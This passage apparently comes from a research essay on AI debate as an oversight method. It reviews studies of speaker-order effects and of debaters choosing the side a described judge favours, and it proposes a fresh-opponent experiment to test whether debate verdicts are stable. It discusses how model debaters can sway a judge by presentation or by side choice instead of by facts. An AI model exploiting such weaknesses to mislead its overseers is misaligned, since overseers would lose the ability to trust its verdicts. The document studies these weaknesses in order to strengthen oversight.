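In theory, the last speaker has an advantage when one more fact can reverse the verdict. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared debates in which two models take turns with debates in which they speak at the same time. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

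When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, or five of the six. Each pairing had 290 verdicts, so a win rate of 56% or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

But the design may have favoured the second speaker for another reason. The first speaker chose a side after reading a description of a judge who probably disagreed with its own view. It often switched to the side this judge would prefer, which left the second speaker with the other one. The actual judge had instructions to be objective and didn't play the character described. Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view.

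First speakers may therefore have lost because they had picked the weaker side. The side the judge favoured on a given question won 86% of the time on average, whichever models were debating, so the choice of side mattered. A cleaner test would have each model argue each side twice, once speaking first and once speaking second.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when people judged the detective-story debates. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 debates where the researchers hadn't rewritten either side's speeches, the figures were 75% and 32%. Averaged over both orders, judges did only slightly better than guessing.

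*When Order Matters* (2026) also reports a bias towards the first speaker, but in discussions where models answer questions together. It points out that changing the order also changes what the models say, because later speakers respond to what they have read.

These results don't contradict the theory, because the experiments didn't create the conditions for a last-speaker advantage. The moral dilemmas had no file of hidden facts, and the closing rebuttals in the detective stories couldn't introduce new evidence. With people, the first speaker may have gained from framing the question, as Kovařík and Carey suggested. The warning sign they described still appeared in the unaltered detective debates, where reversing the order changed accuracy by 43 points, so those verdicts depended heavily on something other than the facts.

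### A test with a fresh opponent

None of these experiments tests whether a verdict reached at the end of training would change if a new opponent added evidence. Google DeepMind's debaters faced opponents from the same training run, who saw the same problem. Arcadia Alignment's critics chose from a fixed pool of critiques. Removing rebuttals shows whether the original debaters' extra arguments matter, but a new opponent might have found better ones.

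A suitable experiment could use invented case files like the one about the pumps. A program would write each file so that the correct verdict follows from all its documents taken together, with some documents cancelling the effect of others. Before training, the researchers would seal a few documents so that neither debater could use them. The debaters would see the rest of the file, the judge would see only what they disclose, and software would check every quotation.

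They would then train debaters under a single-move protocol and several multi-stage protocols, all with the same limit on the total number of documents. Otherwise, longer debates might do better only because the judge reads more. When further training stops helping, the researchers would freeze the debaters, collect verdicts on new files, and reopen each debate in several ways:

| Who reopens the debate | What they may add | What a changed verdict would suggest |
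|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the judge reads it again | Nothing | The judge is inconsistent |
| The original loser | Any document it could already see | The debate ended too soon |
| A fresh opponent | Arguments but no documents | Presentation can sway the judge |
| A fresh opponent | Any document the loser could see | Training missed a winning reply |
| A fresh opponent | Sealed documents too | The debaters lacked evidence |

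The fresh opponent should come from a different family of models, because a copy of the loser might overlook or avoid the same arguments the loser did. It would train against the frozen winner on other files, taking either side. After the fresh opponent adds something, the winner should be able to answer, and the exchange should continue until neither has anything to add, so that the fresh opponent doesn't automatically get the last word.

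Comparing the fourth row with the second comes closest to testing whether equilibrium protects a verdict. If the original loser can't overturn a verdict with another turn but a fresh opponent can, using the same documents, the debaters had stopped improving before they reached equilibrium. If the original loser can overturn it, the debaters may have been in equilibrium under rules that allowed too few turns. A verdict can fail the harder test in the last row and still be stable.

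The researchers should count true and false verdicts separately, because a fresh opponent can overturn a verdict for two different reasons. If the verdict was false, the protocol had ended the debate before the judge reached the truth, but if it was true, more debate has misled the judge. By conventional statistical standards, the researchers would need about 430 true verdicts under each protocol to distinguish one in which 5% are overturned from one in which 10% are.

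A fresh opponent may fail because it is a poor debater. Since the files are invented, the researchers can check for this by working out in advance which documents would overturn each verdict, then counting how often the opponent had such a document and didn't use it.
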